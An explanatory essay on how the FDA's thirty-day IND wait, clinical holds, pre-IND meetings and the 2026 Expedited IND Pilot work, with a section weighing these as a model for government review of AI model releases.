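# The FDA's thirty-day wait and clinical hold as a model for AI release review

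## The two permissions a new drug needs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines in the United States, and a company developing a new drug needs its permission first to test the drug in people and later to sell it. To start a trial, the company files its plans, and if thirty days pass without an objection from FDA, the trial may begin. FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend a running one. But the company cannot sell the drug until FDA approves it, however long that takes.

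### Before the first human dose

Development starts with tests in cells and animals, for which FDA does not require an application. The federal rules on experimental drugs exempt a drug meant solely for test tubes and laboratory animals, as long as the supplier ships it properly (*Investigational New Drug Application*, June 2026 text, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). The test results matter later because they are usually the main evidence about a drug that no person has yet taken.

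Before a trial can begin, its sponsor must file an investigational new drug application (IND). The sponsor is the company, university, government agency or individual that takes responsibility for the trial. Section 505 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which U.S. Code (2020) prints as section 355 of title 21, requires the sponsor to describe the trial's design and supply the nonclinical data FDA needs to assess the drug's safety for that trial. These data come from animal, cell and laboratory studies. The sponsor must also supply chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC) information, which shows what the product is and how the sponsor keeps its quality steady.

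The regulations set no fixed amount for this information, which depends on the novelty of the drug, the extent of earlier study, the known or suspected risks and the phase of testing. Sponsors seem to err on the side of sending too much. According to a government roadmap summarised in *FDA in Flux* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, they frequently send more manufacturing data than a first trial calls for, such as more stability data than the length of the study requires.

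Legally, an IND is an exemption from the rule that a drug needs marketing approval before a company may ship it. Once in effect, it lifts that requirement only for trials. The sponsor still may not sell or test-market the drug, or promote it as safe or effective. The sponsor needs FDA's written authorization to charge for the drug in a trial, and even then may recover only its direct costs.

An IND goes to one of two FDA centres. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) reviews drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) reviews biological products, including cell and gene therapies.

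Participants have two further protections. An institutional review board (IRB) is an ethics committee that must approve the trial, separately from FDA. Informed consent is a participant's agreement to take part after the investigator has explained that the drug is experimental; the law allows a few exceptions, for instance where obtaining consent is not feasible. A sponsor may go to the IRB before or after the thirty days are up. But even with the board's approval, the sponsor cannot start the study, or recruit for it, until the IND takes effect, as Advarra, which runs such boards, notes in *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*. The common industry phrase "30-day hold" is rather confusing because it refers to the thirty-day wait that applies to INDs generally, whereas a clinical hold is a separate order that FDA may never have reason to issue.

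### Three phases of testing in people

The regulations divide the human testing of a new drug into three phases, which generally follow one another but may overlap.

Phase 1 includes the first trial in humans. The phase generally enrols 20 to 80 people in total, either healthy volunteers or patients, under close monitoring. Investigators study how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Early evidence that the drug works is welcome but is not the main purpose.

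In phase 2, investigators give the drug to patients who have the disease it is meant to treat, usually no more than several hundred, to find out whether it works for a particular use and what its common short-term side effects are. These trials are typically controlled, meaning that some patients receive a placebo or another treatment for comparison. Phase 3 trials usually enroll several hundred to several thousand people and provide the fuller evidence that FDA needs to weigh benefit against risk and that doctors need on the label.

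In phase 1, FDA's review concentrates on the safety and rights of the participants. From phase 2 onwards, FDA also considers whether the trial is scientifically good enough to produce data that could support approval. One IND may cover several phases, so a sponsor does not ordinarily have to wait another thirty days before each new trial, but FDA can impose a hold at any time during testing. FDA also gets more information as testing proceeds, because a sponsor must report on every study once a year and must notify FDA within seven calendar days of learning of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the sponsor suspects the drug caused.

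### What a hold does to a trial and its patients

A full hold stops every trial under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one. During a hold, the sponsor may not start anyone on the drug, whether or not the trial has begun. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, people already taking the drug are expected to stop unless FDA specifically permits them to continue for their safety.

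A clinical hold is harsher than the word "hold" suggests. A patient with a fatal disease who seems to be doing well on an experimental drug must stop taking it unless FDA makes an exception.

A hold also changes what happens when FDA does not respond. Normally, the sponsor may start the trial once thirty days pass without word from FDA. If FDA imposes a hold, the sponsor must send a complete response, which addresses every deficiency in the hold letter, and FDA then has thirty calendar days to answer. If FDA misses that deadline, the trial remains stopped, because the regulations explicitly require the sponsor to wait for FDA to lift the hold.

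### Permission to sell

A sponsor that believes its trials have made the case files a marketing application, which asks for permission to sell the drug. By law, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, acting through FDA, must refuse if tests show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. The second ground is much easier for a reviewer to find. The Secretary must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its maker claims, which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Since 1997 FDA has been able to accept one such trial with confirmatory evidence, but it still usually expected two or more. *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, published by FDA Law Blog in 2026, listed that default among the things FDA had begun to revisit.

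The two permissions differ in who has to make the case and in what happens if FDA does nothing. FDA can keep a drug off the market just by finding that the sponsor's evidence falls short. To stop a trial on safety grounds, it has to find that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants, and it has thirty days to do so if it wants to stop a new trial before anyone takes the drug.

The contrast between the two permissions is not absolute. The FDA may also impose a hold because an IND contains too little information to assess the risks, so a sponsor gains nothing by leaving information out. And permission to test works much like permission to sell in the unusual case where researchers want to give an experimental drug without informed consent, as in some emergency medicine. They may not begin until the FDA has authorized the trial in writing.

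The rule for starting human trials is easier to meet because FDA cannot demand proof that a drug is safe in people before anyone has given it to people. FDA can limit the damage if the drug turns out to be harmful, and a phase 1 trial already does much of this by exposing a few dozen closely watched participants instead of everyone with a prescription.

### How the law came to treat testing and sale differently

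Before 1962, a company could also sell a new drug if the government did not object in time. A marketing application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government postponed the date, which it could do up to the 180th day, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code. This was roughly the same as today's thirty-day wait, but it was longer and applied to sales.

The drug amendments of October 1962 barred companies from selling a drug until FDA approved it, and required evidence that the drug was effective as well as safe. Officials had 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing. A missed deadline no longer put the drug on the market. The law also tightened the rules on human testing, but did not go as far. It allowed the government to demand reports of preclinical tests before a trial, and it required subjects'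 consent, with exceptions that left much to the investigators' judgment.

FDA rewrote its IND regulations in March 1987 and put the grounds and procedures for clinical holds into them. It explained its choices in replies to public comments, published in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. One commenter wanted FDA to be able to stop a phase 1 trial for poor scientific design, arguing that nobody can judge a study's safety without judging its science. Others thought FDA should not stop a trial in any phase merely because it disliked the science. FDA decided to review phase 1 trials for safety alone, to remove obstacles to innovation at that early stage, and to hold a later trial over its design only if the plan was "clearly deficient". It admitted that some poorly designed phase 1 studies would go ahead, but thought this unlikely to happen often and not a significant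 safety concern, since it would still have reviewed those studies for participants' safety.

Commenters also wanted more protection for sponsors. One asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of any other kind. Another proposed that a hold imposed for reasons other than the safety and rights of participants should have no effect until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. FDA refused both, arguing that its reviewers had little time to decide whether a trial should start and that a sponsor could significantly change a running trial without telling FDA in advance. This seems reasonable, at least for the start of a trial. If appeals could suspend a hold, the trial could begin during the appeal, and the thirty-day wait would protect very few people. The drawback is that a mistaken hold harms the sponsor until FDA corrects it.

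Until 1997 the clinical hold rested on FDA's regulations. That year Congress wrote both the hold and the thirty-day start into section 505(i) of the Act. The statute lets the government stop a trial "at any time", either because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants or for other reasons set by regulation, including those already in force, so the 1987 grounds survived. It also gives sponsors some rights that FDA cannot take away by rewriting its own rules. FDA must give the basis for a hold, confirm it in writing, and answer a written request to lift it within thirty days. FDA also cannot lengthen the thirty-day wait for ordinary trials without going back to Congress.

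There is currently pressure to make early trials quicker to start. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, announced Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to speed up early clinical research in the United States. Most of the programme consists of proposals, non-binding draft guidance and voluntary pilots, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out, and none of these can change the statute.

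### Why the model comes up for AI

Officials and researchers who want powerful AI models checked before release have cited FDA because it is a familiar example of an agency that can stop a product in advance. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that AI models should come out once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). That October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Both men were comparing AI release to the permission to sell a drug. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 is closer to the permission to test, at least in length. It provides for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though developers take part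 voluntarily (Newsday, 2026). There has been much less discussion of whether the thirty-day wait and clinical hold, which let a trial begin after thirty days unless FDA objects, would be a better model for a power to delay AI releases. There has also been little discussion of where an AI release stops resembling a small drug trial.

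## How an application takes effect after thirty days

The thirty-day wait starts on the day FDA receives an investigational new drug application (IND), and FDA must tell the sponsor that date in writing. Under 21 CFR 312.40, the IND takes effect thirty days later unless FDA has notified the sponsor of a clinical hold, or sooner if FDA notifies the sponsor that the trials may begin. Until the IND takes effect, no investigator may give the drug to anyone, and the sponsor may not ship it to investigators unless FDA authorizes earlier shipment.

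FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the manual for CDER staff, specifies that the thirty days are calendar days. Reviewers therefore get about twenty working days, less the time the file takes to reach them. In 1987 one commenter wanted the clock to start only when the IND reached the scientific reviewers. FDA rejected the change, saying that thirty days had only rarely been too short for an adequate first review and that in those cases it had "invariably" obtained the sponsor's agreement to wait. Sponsors may not have felt very free to refuse, since FDA could have imposed a hold instead.

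### What the sponsor must file

Section 312.23 lists the contents of an IND. On the cover sheet, the sponsor promises not to begin any study before the IND takes effect and to have an IRB review every study. A general plan covers the coming year: the conditions to be treated, the kinds of trial, the estimated number of patients and any especially serious risks. In 1987 FDA expected this plan to be no more than two or three pages long, and allowed sponsors to depart from it.

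The rest of the file supplies the evidence. The protocol, the written design of a trial, can be fairly loose in phase 1, but it must estimate the number of participants, state whom the trial excludes for safety, describe the dosing plan and detail the monitoring needed for safety, such as blood tests. The investigator's brochure summarises the drug's known effects and risks for the doctors who will give it. The CMC section must show, among other things, that the product will stay stable throughout the trial. The sponsor must also report any earlier use of the drug in people and name any country that withdrew it over safety or effectiveness.

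In a first-in-human trial, the nonclinical data matter most. The sponsor must have concluded from these data that the trial is reasonably safe, and must name the people who reached that conclusion and give their qualifications. The FDA therefore checks a judgement that the sponsor has already made and signed.

The sponsor must tabulate in full the data from each animal study that mainly supports safety. Many commenters objected in 1987, and some wanted to send summaries and let FDA ask for details as needed. FDA refused because averages can hide severe reactions in individual animals and because asking for the details later would delay the review. Another commenter wanted sponsors to send raw data, arguing that reviewers needed it to check the sponsor's interpretation within thirty days. FDA refused that too, because irrelevant data could overload the reviewers.

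### Who reviews it and who decides

Specialists in pharmacology, toxicology, chemistry and clinical medicine each review their own part of the IND, a division of labour that goes back at least to FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983). At CDER a team leader signs each review and should file a separate one if he or she disagrees. A project manager passes both views to the director of the review division, who makes the final decision. The director may consult the head of the office above but may not delegate the decision to anyone below.

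CBER works in much the same way, according to FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), the centre's procedure for holds. Staff must get their branch chief's agreement before raising a concern with the sponsor. At least two business days before the deadline, the project manager then sends the team's recommendation to the director of the clinical division, who decides.

A single reviewer cannot stop a trial, and the decision does not have to reach the head of FDA. FDA said in 1983 that it wanted division directors to approve all holds so that similar drugs would get similar treatment. In a January 2026 revision, CBER removed a step in which staff notified its senior leadership of a hold.

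### Early clearance, silence or a hold

FDA can end the wait early by sending a safe-to-proceed letter. The trial may then start as soon as the IRB has approved it.

If FDA has not ordered the sponsor to stop by day thirty, the sponsor can begin the trial without FDA's approval. In 1987 some commenters thought the word "application" obscured this, and one proposed calling the filing a "notice". FDA agreed that sponsors do not need its approval but kept the familiar name, defining it as synonymous with the older title, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug". A company that calls its drug "FDA-approved for human trials" is therefore overstating what FDA did.

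To impose a hold, FDA must notify the sponsor by day thirty. It may do so by telephone, fax or secure email. When CDER telephones a company, the division director joins the call. If day thirty falls on a weekend or holiday, CBER staff contact the sponsor on the last working day before it. If it is a Sunday, they have to finish by day 28.

### What can wait until day sixty

Under CDER's internal deadlines, a reviewer who recommends a hold should finish the written review by day thirty. If that is impossible, the reviewer may write a memo describing the deficiencies by then and finish the full review by day sixty. Reviewers who do not recommend a hold have until day sixty.

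This means that a trial can lawfully begin a month before FDA completes some of its reviews. The reviewers must still decide by day thirty whether they see grounds for a hold, and can put off only the writing. But the first volunteer may take the drug before FDA has recorded its reasons for not objecting.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, was concerned about this kind of gap in the 1980s. GAO's *Improvements Needed in Clinical Testing of Anticancer Drugs* recommended that reviewers of new anticancer drugs document, within thirty days of filing, that they were satisfied patients would be safe. In August 1983 FDA issued a memorandum stressing that reviewers needed to document thirty-day reviews. The 2018 manual seems to require less documentation, at least from a reviewer who found nothing wrong. Without a written finding of safety, the lack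 of an objection does not show that anyone checked.

The deadline also affects what reviewers look for. By day thirty, CDER has to determine whether there may be grounds for a hold. It does not have to find that the drug is promising or the trial worth running, and its manual discourages reviewers from raising deficiencies that would matter in a marketing application. Reviewers can still send other comments, but the sponsor does not have to act on them unless they come with a hold order. FDA explained this restraint in 1987 by saying that about 80 percent of early investigations never lead to a marketing application, so perfecting their design would mostly waste effort, provided that participants were safe.

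If reviewers are still undecided on day thirty, FDA must let the trial start, persuade the sponsor to wait, or justify a hold, which it can do on the ground that the file contains too little information. CBER tries to avoid this by asking for missing information by day 21, as resources allow. That leaves nine days for the sponsor to answer and for staff to read the answer.

### Later trials under the same IND

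The thirty-day wait generally applies only once. Under section 312.30, a sponsor whose IND is in effect can start a new trial as soon as it has submitted the protocol to FDA and obtained IRB approval, in either order.

The same two steps apply to significant changes in a trial that has already begun, such as raising the dose above the planned level, exposing participants for longer, enrolling many more people, adding or dropping a control group, or dropping a safety test. If a phase 1 change does not affect critical safety assessments, the sponsor need only mention it in the annual report. A sponsor can make a change immediately, and tell FDA and the IRB afterwards, to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants.

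In 1987 FDA noted that submitting an amendment does not delay the change it describes, and confirmed that the first filing may cover only the study the sponsor wants to run at the end of the thirty days. A sponsor can therefore open an IND with one small trial and add larger ones later. In the extreme case, FDA gets thirty days to review a trial in twenty volunteers but no guaranteed time to review a later trial in several thousand patients.

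One reason for this apparently backward arrangement is that by phase 3, FDA has seen results from people and can impose a hold at any time. Another is that the sponsor already has reason to consult FDA in advance, because FDA will later judge the drug on the trial's results. The arrangement relies on FDA reading amendments promptly, but section 312.30 sets no deadline for that. GAO's 1983 report *Clinical Testing of Anticancer Drugs* found that FDA did not always receive amendments from sponsors or review them promptly. That finding concerned one class of drugs more than forty years ago, so it is weak evidence about present practice. CBER staff are now supposed to review amendments as they arrive.

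The single wait has exceptions. As the previous section mentioned, trials that enrol people without their consent need a separate IND and FDA's written authorization. Another exception is a treatment protocol under expanded access, which lets patients receive an experimental drug as treatment outside an ordinary trial. At CBER, such a protocol has the same thirty-day wait as a new IND.

### Studies that need no IND

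Some human studies never start the clock because they need no IND. Under section 312.2, a study of a drug already lawfully sold in the United States is exempt if it meets all of these conditions:

- The sponsor does not intend it to support a new use or another significant change in the drug's labelling.
- If the product is a prescription drug, the sponsor does not intend the study to support a significant change in its advertising.
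- The dose, the route by which patients take the drug, the patient group and other factors do not significantly increase the risks or make them less acceptable.
- The study has IRB review and follows the rules on informed consent.
- Nobody promotes or sells the drug for the use under study.

In 1987 FDA gave examples of how the risk condition works. Testing a capsule of a drug sold as a tablet would not usually require an IND, but changing to an intravenous form normally would. FDA included the wording about acceptability in response to a comment. A high dose may be reasonable for a patient with a very serious illness but unreasonable for one with a mild illness, even if the side effects are identical.

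Investigators generally make this judgement themselves, although FDA will advise them if they ask. FDA expected doctors to be able to do this because they weigh risks in ordinary medical practice. It also said that it would not later reject a study's results merely because the study lacked an IND, if the investigator had reasonably believed that the exemption applied. FDA aimed to relieve academic researchers of paperwork and let reviewers concentrate on riskier trials.

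The remaining, narrower exemptions cover a few blood-testing products when a doctor uses them to confirm a diagnosis that an established test has already made, and placebos in studies that would not otherwise need an IND. The IND rules also do not apply when a doctor, in ordinary practice, prescribes an approved drug for a use not on its label.

### Where the thirty days came from

The thirty-day wait is older than the 1987 rules, though the year it began is less clear. The article *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* describes it as part of the system under the 1962 amendments. FDA called it the existing procedure in 1983 and "longstanding practice" in 1987. Congress did not write the wait into the Act until 1997, so it seems to have begun as FDA's own rule.

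GAO (1983) explained that the wait gave FDA time to determine whether it had any safety concerns about the proposed study. This does not explain why the wait should be thirty days rather than twenty or sixty. In 1987, FDA defended the length by saying that reviewers had managed within it, so there was no need for a change.

In the early 1980s FDA considered letting sponsors submit their first INDs to private "outside review boards" instead of to the agency. Supporters thought that FDA was overregulating early research by examining matters such as study design, and that outside experts would concentrate on safety. Opponents replied that outside review would save little time, since research could already proceed within thirty days of filing in 90 percent of cases. They also worried that sponsors would shop around for permissive boards, and that a board might lose its independence if its institution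 depended on the sponsor's money. Six comments on the 1983 proposal supported the idea and twelve opposed it. FDA invited proposals for a pilot programme in 1987, but the final rule kept IND review at the agency.

### The 1987 argument over procedure

The short thirty-day review period also became FDA's main argument for keeping hold procedures informal. The proposed rules committed FDA to trying to discuss a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. One commenter complained that this could mean anything from a casual attempt to telephone to a formal meeting. Besides the 48 hours' notice described in the previous section, the commenter wanted sponsors to have a right to meet or telephone the responsible official before any hold took effect.

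FDA replied that the informality was due to the short review period and sponsors' freedom to change their trials later. The agency promised a good-faith attempt at discussion but would not specify its form, because that would depend on how imminent the danger was and whether the right people were available on both sides.

The argument is reasonable given a thirty-day limit. Guaranteeing 48 hours' notice would in effect have moved the deadline for a new IND up to day 28, and guaranteeing a meeting might have moved it earlier still. But FDA treated the limit as fixed, when in 1987 both the thirty-day wait and the amendment rule were its own regulations. It could have proposed a longer wait to make room for a hearing. That would have delayed every sponsor for the benefit of the minority facing a hold, so FDA probably made the better choice.

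FDA accepted some smaller requests. It wrote into the rule its practice of briefly explaining a hold when imposing it, and it agreed to specify which studies a hold covers. If only one of several investigators was unqualified, the hold would ordinarily stop only that investigator's study. But the final rule gave FDA thirty days to provide the full written explanation, up from fifteen in the draft, because the agency had decided that fifteen might not be enough for a complete account. A sponsor can thus learn of a hold on day thirty and wait until day sixty for the full reasons.

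## Meetings and negotiation before and during the thirty days

FDA puts only a minority of new INDs on hold. In fiscal year 2013 CDER held 125 of 1,410, a figure the nonprofit National Center for Health Research quoted to FDA in *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026). The share is low partly because sponsors have several chances to avoid a hold. They can ask FDA for advice before filing, answer reviewers' questions or change the trial during the thirty days, and withdraw the IND if those steps fail.

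### Asking FDA before filing

A pre-IND meeting is a discussion between a sponsor and the FDA division that will review its IND. Federal regulations expressly offer one only for drugs against life-threatening or severely debilitating illnesses, mainly so that the two sides can agree on the nonclinical studies needed before human testing. In practice, any sponsor can request one. Suitable topics, according to the FDA, include the rationale for testing the drug in people, the design of nonclinical studies and the data the IND must contain.

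The sponsor first sends the division a letter that describes the product and gives a proposed agenda, specific objectives, preliminary questions and the people it would like to attend from both sides. In its advice to small companies on these letters, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, suggests that it may be more productive to list subjects, such as the choice of animal model, and let FDA find the right reviewer (NIH, 2023). The sponsor also sends a package of background information. For manufacturing questions, this contains a brief CMC summary and the development plan and timeline, according to training slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2021).

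FDA and the drug industry agreed on target dates for meetings as part of the performance goals for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, which accompany the fees companies pay towards the cost of review. FDA aims to answer a request for a pre-IND meeting within 21 days and to hold the meeting within 60 days of receiving the request, so a sponsor may wait twice as long for advice as FDA has to review the IND itself. The sponsor should send its package at least 30 days before the meeting, and FDA aims to issue minutes within 30 days after it.

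Sponsors can ask for written answers instead of a meeting, and FDA can decide that written answers are enough even if the sponsor wanted to meet. The sixty-day goal applies either way. Sponsors may send clarifying questions within 20 days of receiving the answers or the meeting minutes, and FDA aims to reply within another 20 days.

FDA's advice at the meeting does not bind it. This is partly unavoidable, since reviewers at this stage often see plans and summaries, and a toxicology study may later produce unexpected results. The meeting is optional, but skipping it can be expensive because a sponsor that learns of FDA's doubts only after filing may have to repeat a finished study. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) recommends settling the animal model and study design with FDA at this meeting, while the sponsor can still change its plans.

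Developers of novel biologics can get advice earlier still, at an INTERACT meeting. CBER introduced these meetings for products so new that the developer does not yet know which studies to plan, and CDER now offers them too. FDA aims to hold the meeting within 75 days of the request, which must include the sponsor's background package. *Adeno-Associated Virus Gene Therapy Development*, a review of one common type of gene therapy, presents INTERACT and pre-IND meetings as options for getting FDA's views on animal models, manufacturing and the outline of the trial while the developer can still change its plans.

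### Questions during the review

After the sponsor files the IND, reviewers can send information requests for missing data or an explanation. These requests do not pause the thirty-day wait. Like reviewers' other comments, they do not bind the sponsor without a hold order, but ignoring one is usually unwise because the missing information may itself justify a hold.

When a deficiency is serious enough that it may be grounds for a hold, section 312.42(c) requires FDA to attempt the discussion described in the previous section, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. That exception should seldom apply to a new IND, since nobody in the proposed trial has taken the drug yet.

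Suppose that in the third week an FDA toxicologist decides the planned starting dose is too close to one that harmed animals. FDA can tell the sponsor, and if the sponsor lowers the dose before day thirty, the trial starts on time without a hold order. Both sides have reason to settle. The sponsor wants to avoid a hold, which has no automatic end. The division director would have to justify a hold in writing, and may prefer a small protocol change to a month or more of further correspondence.

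The sponsor is probably in a weaker position than FDA, particularly near the deadline, when it has little time to argue and may accept a change it thinks unnecessary. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a trial that a sponsor changed under pressure looks the same in the hold statistics as one that FDA never questioned.

### Withdrawing to avoid a hold

A sponsor that cannot fix the problem in time can withdraw the IND, so FDA has no proposed trial to hold. The sponsor can then do the missing work and file again, which starts a new thirty-day wait.

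Withdrawal also has a procedural advantage. A sponsor on hold must keep waiting even if FDA misses its deadline to answer, but one that withdraws and files again may start on day thirty if it hears nothing. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, because reviewers who have just found a serious problem will probably look for it in the new file.

Withdrawals distort hold rates. Leaving them out understates how often FDA's objections stopped a trial, but sponsors also withdraw for other reasons, so counting every withdrawal overstates it. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers the 739 INDs for plant-based products that FDA received through 2020, of which 254 concerned cancer. It combines holds and withdrawals, which together made up 26 percent of FDA's initial outcomes for the cancer products and 25 percent for the rest. Other initial actions,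 including information requests and findings that the study needed no IND, made up 5 percent and 17 percent, respectively. The combined figures do not show how many sponsors withdrew because a hold was coming. Plant-based products are also unusual, so the percentages are a poor guide to drugs in general.

### Whether early advice prevents holds

There is little evidence that sponsors who have pre-IND meetings get fewer holds, as they should if the meetings work. The figures FDA has promoted are about development time instead. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *Pre-IND, End-Of-Phase II Meetings Can Decrease Development Time, FDA Says* that new drugs and biologics whose sponsors had pre-IND meetings went through clinical development faster, especially those for rare diseases. But this comparison covers only products that reached a marketing application. It leaves out any drug whose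 sponsor gave up after a hold, so it cannot show whether the meetings prevented holds.

*Advanced therapy medicinal products in China* attributes a marked fall in the share of cell and gene therapy INDs that China's regulator rejects to meetings before filing, which the regulator has encouraged since 2018. That year, the regulator also cut its review from 90 days to 60 and began to let applications take effect without express approval. Developers were also gaining experience. The meetings may well have helped, but it is difficult to separate their effect from that of the other changes.

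Even a direct comparison of American hold rates would have a selection problem, because sponsors choose whether to ask for a meeting. Well-organised companies with good advisers may be more likely to ask, and they would probably get fewer holds anyway, so the meetings would look more effective than they are. Companies with strange or risky products also have more reason to ask, but they would probably get more holds anyway, which would make the meetings look less effective. Without knowing which effect is larger, one cannot tell whether a simple comparison would overstate or understate the benefit of meetings. It would help to compare sponsors with similar products and experience, or to find periods when FDA turned down requests for lack of staff.

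### FDA's criticism of its own process

In the summer of 2026 Karim Mikhail, then acting director of CBER, argued in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that the pre-IND process no longer works well. He wrote that FDA expects a single meeting to resolve nonclinical, clinical and manufacturing questions, but that one non-binding conversation is rarely enough for complex products. He also wrote that FDA's guidance was not written specifically for phase 1, so sponsors do not know what FDA needs and, fearing a hold, routinely send too much.

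The complaint about excess data is plausible, because a sponsor may run an unnecessary study, and lose time and money, to reduce the risk of a hold. FDA has begun to address this by stating its requirements more clearly. It updated a web page on manufacturing data for CDER's phase 1 trials, and estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months by producing only the data that phase requires. It has also opened a telephone and email contact centre for phase 1 questions.

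The complaint about the single meeting is in effect about staffing, since no statute limits sponsors to one conversation. The regulations encourage meetings as far as FDA's resources permit, and FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) cites "longstanding resource constraints facing FDA reviewers". The notice proposes that outside institutions supply part of the advice that FDA staff have little time to give.

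### How the Expedited IND Pilot works

FDA launched the Expedited IND Pilot, a voluntary program for first-in-human trials, on September 15, 2026, as part of Operation TrialBlazer. The pilot relies on what FDA calls qualified research institutions (QRIs), which can be academic medical centres, hospital networks, regulatory advisers or contract research organisations (companies that run trials for drug developers).

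The steps are as follows:

1. A sponsor finds a prospective QRI, and the two apply to FDA together.
2. The QRI screens for conflicts of interest and signs an agreement with the sponsor. It then meets the sponsor regularly and gives written recommendations on the nonclinical, manufacturing and clinical parts of the IND.
3. The sponsor takes each part to FDA as it matures, along with questions. The nonclinical part normally comes first, then manufacturing, then the trial protocol. FDA gives feedback on each, and the QRI's recommendations go to FDA through a shared online platform.
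4. Once there is a draft protocol, the IRB can begin its review, and the sponsor can start negotiating contracts with the hospitals or clinics that will run the trial.
5. When the sponsor submits the last part, the IND counts as filed and the thirty-day clock starts, as it would for any other IND.

FDA calls the process in its expedited IND pilot a rolling submission, which is slightly misleading. At a webinar on August 6, officials explained that sponsors would discuss each component of the IND with FDA before the formal filing, rather than file finished sections one at a time. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, concluded that the plan was more about rethinking what comes before the thirty-day review than about speeding up the review.

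This seems the right place to look for time. The average gap between a pre-IND meeting and the final IND is more than a year, according to the industry columnist Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, and the start of the trial often comes a full two years after the meeting. Even an instant review would save only a month of that. (Nguyen also writes that the pre-IND meeting typically takes place when the package is nearly complete, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than a year.)

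Part of the proposed time saving needs no pilot. Sponsors can already go to the IRB before FDA finishes its review, although Nguyen notes that most IRB reviews happen afterwards. Sponsors presumably wait because the IRB would have to review the protocol again if FDA changed it. Earlier agreement with FDA would reduce that risk.

The pilot also gives FDA much longer to study a new drug than the law's thirty days, without any change to the law. Reviewers might have the animal data for months before the clock starts. The sponsor gives up some of the protection of a deadline, because the regulations set none for FDA's comments on a draft toxicology package. If the comments are slow, the sponsor can only wait or go ahead without them. In August, Wicks listed the speed of these interim reviews among the unanswered questions.

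It was also unclear how far sponsors could rely on the interim advice. FDA said at the webinar that such advice is generally non-binding, but that it intended to "stay true" to it in the pilot. Doing so would help sponsors but complicate the evaluation. Reviewers who feel committed to earlier advice may hesitate to order a hold, so a fall in holds would not necessarily mean that INDs had improved.

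### Who pays the adviser

FDA received more than 200 comments on the proposal. The most serious concern was financial conflicts of interest, because FDA expects sponsors to pay QRIs directly once the pilot ends and will not set or collect the fees. The National Center for Health Research opposed the pilot as proposed, largely because an institution that wants repeat business has a reason to play down a worrying animal result or accept a risky dose. A guest column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) pointed out that one institution could advise the sponsor for a fee, operate the ethics board that reviews the trial, and run the clinic where it takes place.

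Supporters of the idea also wanted safeguards. The MRCT Center (2026), a clinical trials policy group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, called the pilot's central hypothesis worth testing. It asked FDA to ban payments that depend on a trial getting clearance and to separate the staff who help a sponsor plan its development from those who assess whether the IND is ready. The National Center for Health Research went further on disclosure, asking that FDA see the QRI's unedited assessment and that the public be told if a sponsor altered the analysis.

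FDA's main answer to the concern that it would hand its decision to paid reviewers is that QRIs only advise. The sponsor remains responsible for the IND, and FDA alone decides whether the trial may start. FDA also keeps its powers to inspect trials and to disqualify investigators and ethics boards. The final design includes conflict-of-interest requirements for participants. These measures address that concern, but they do less to reduce the risk that overworked FDA staff will look less closely at a file that a reputable institution has endorsed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), a law firm's note on the proposal, expected legal questions about the basis for FDA's reliance on QRIs.

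A QRI has something to lose by being lax. Nguyen suggests that FDA could treat a full hold on a pilot IND as a sign that the QRI gave poor advice, and could use such cases to set the criteria for any permanent scheme. But if FDA judges QRIs by their clients' holds, they have the same motive as nervous sponsors to recommend extra studies, which is one of the habits the pilot should end.

### An extra layer, and its cost

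*Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarises comments from industry groups, which mostly worried that the pilot would slow things down. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO) thought the main risk was an additional layer of review, especially if FDA had to read both the QRI's report and the underlying data. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) did not see what a QRI would add for a sponsor that had already received enough feedback at a pre-IND meeting. Both wanted to know how FDA would decide which institutions were qualified, and BIO suggested testing candidates with a mock review.

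BIO's concern looks well founded. In its June notice, FDA described staff reviewing the QRI's recommendations on each component, but it also assumed that staff would have reviewed all the components, not just the recommendations, by the time the clock started. If FDA reads everything anyway, the QRI can save reviewers time only by improving the files, which it may do, but nobody has shown this yet. MRCT Center asked FDA to specify which parts of its own review the QRI's work would replace.

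FDA has put off the harder decision about qualifications. Institutions enter the pilot together with a sponsor, and FDA may use the results to design a certification process later. BIO also asked FDA to leave trial sites and ethics review out of the QRI's job, but according to Nguyen, FDA still expects QRIs to support the start of the trial.

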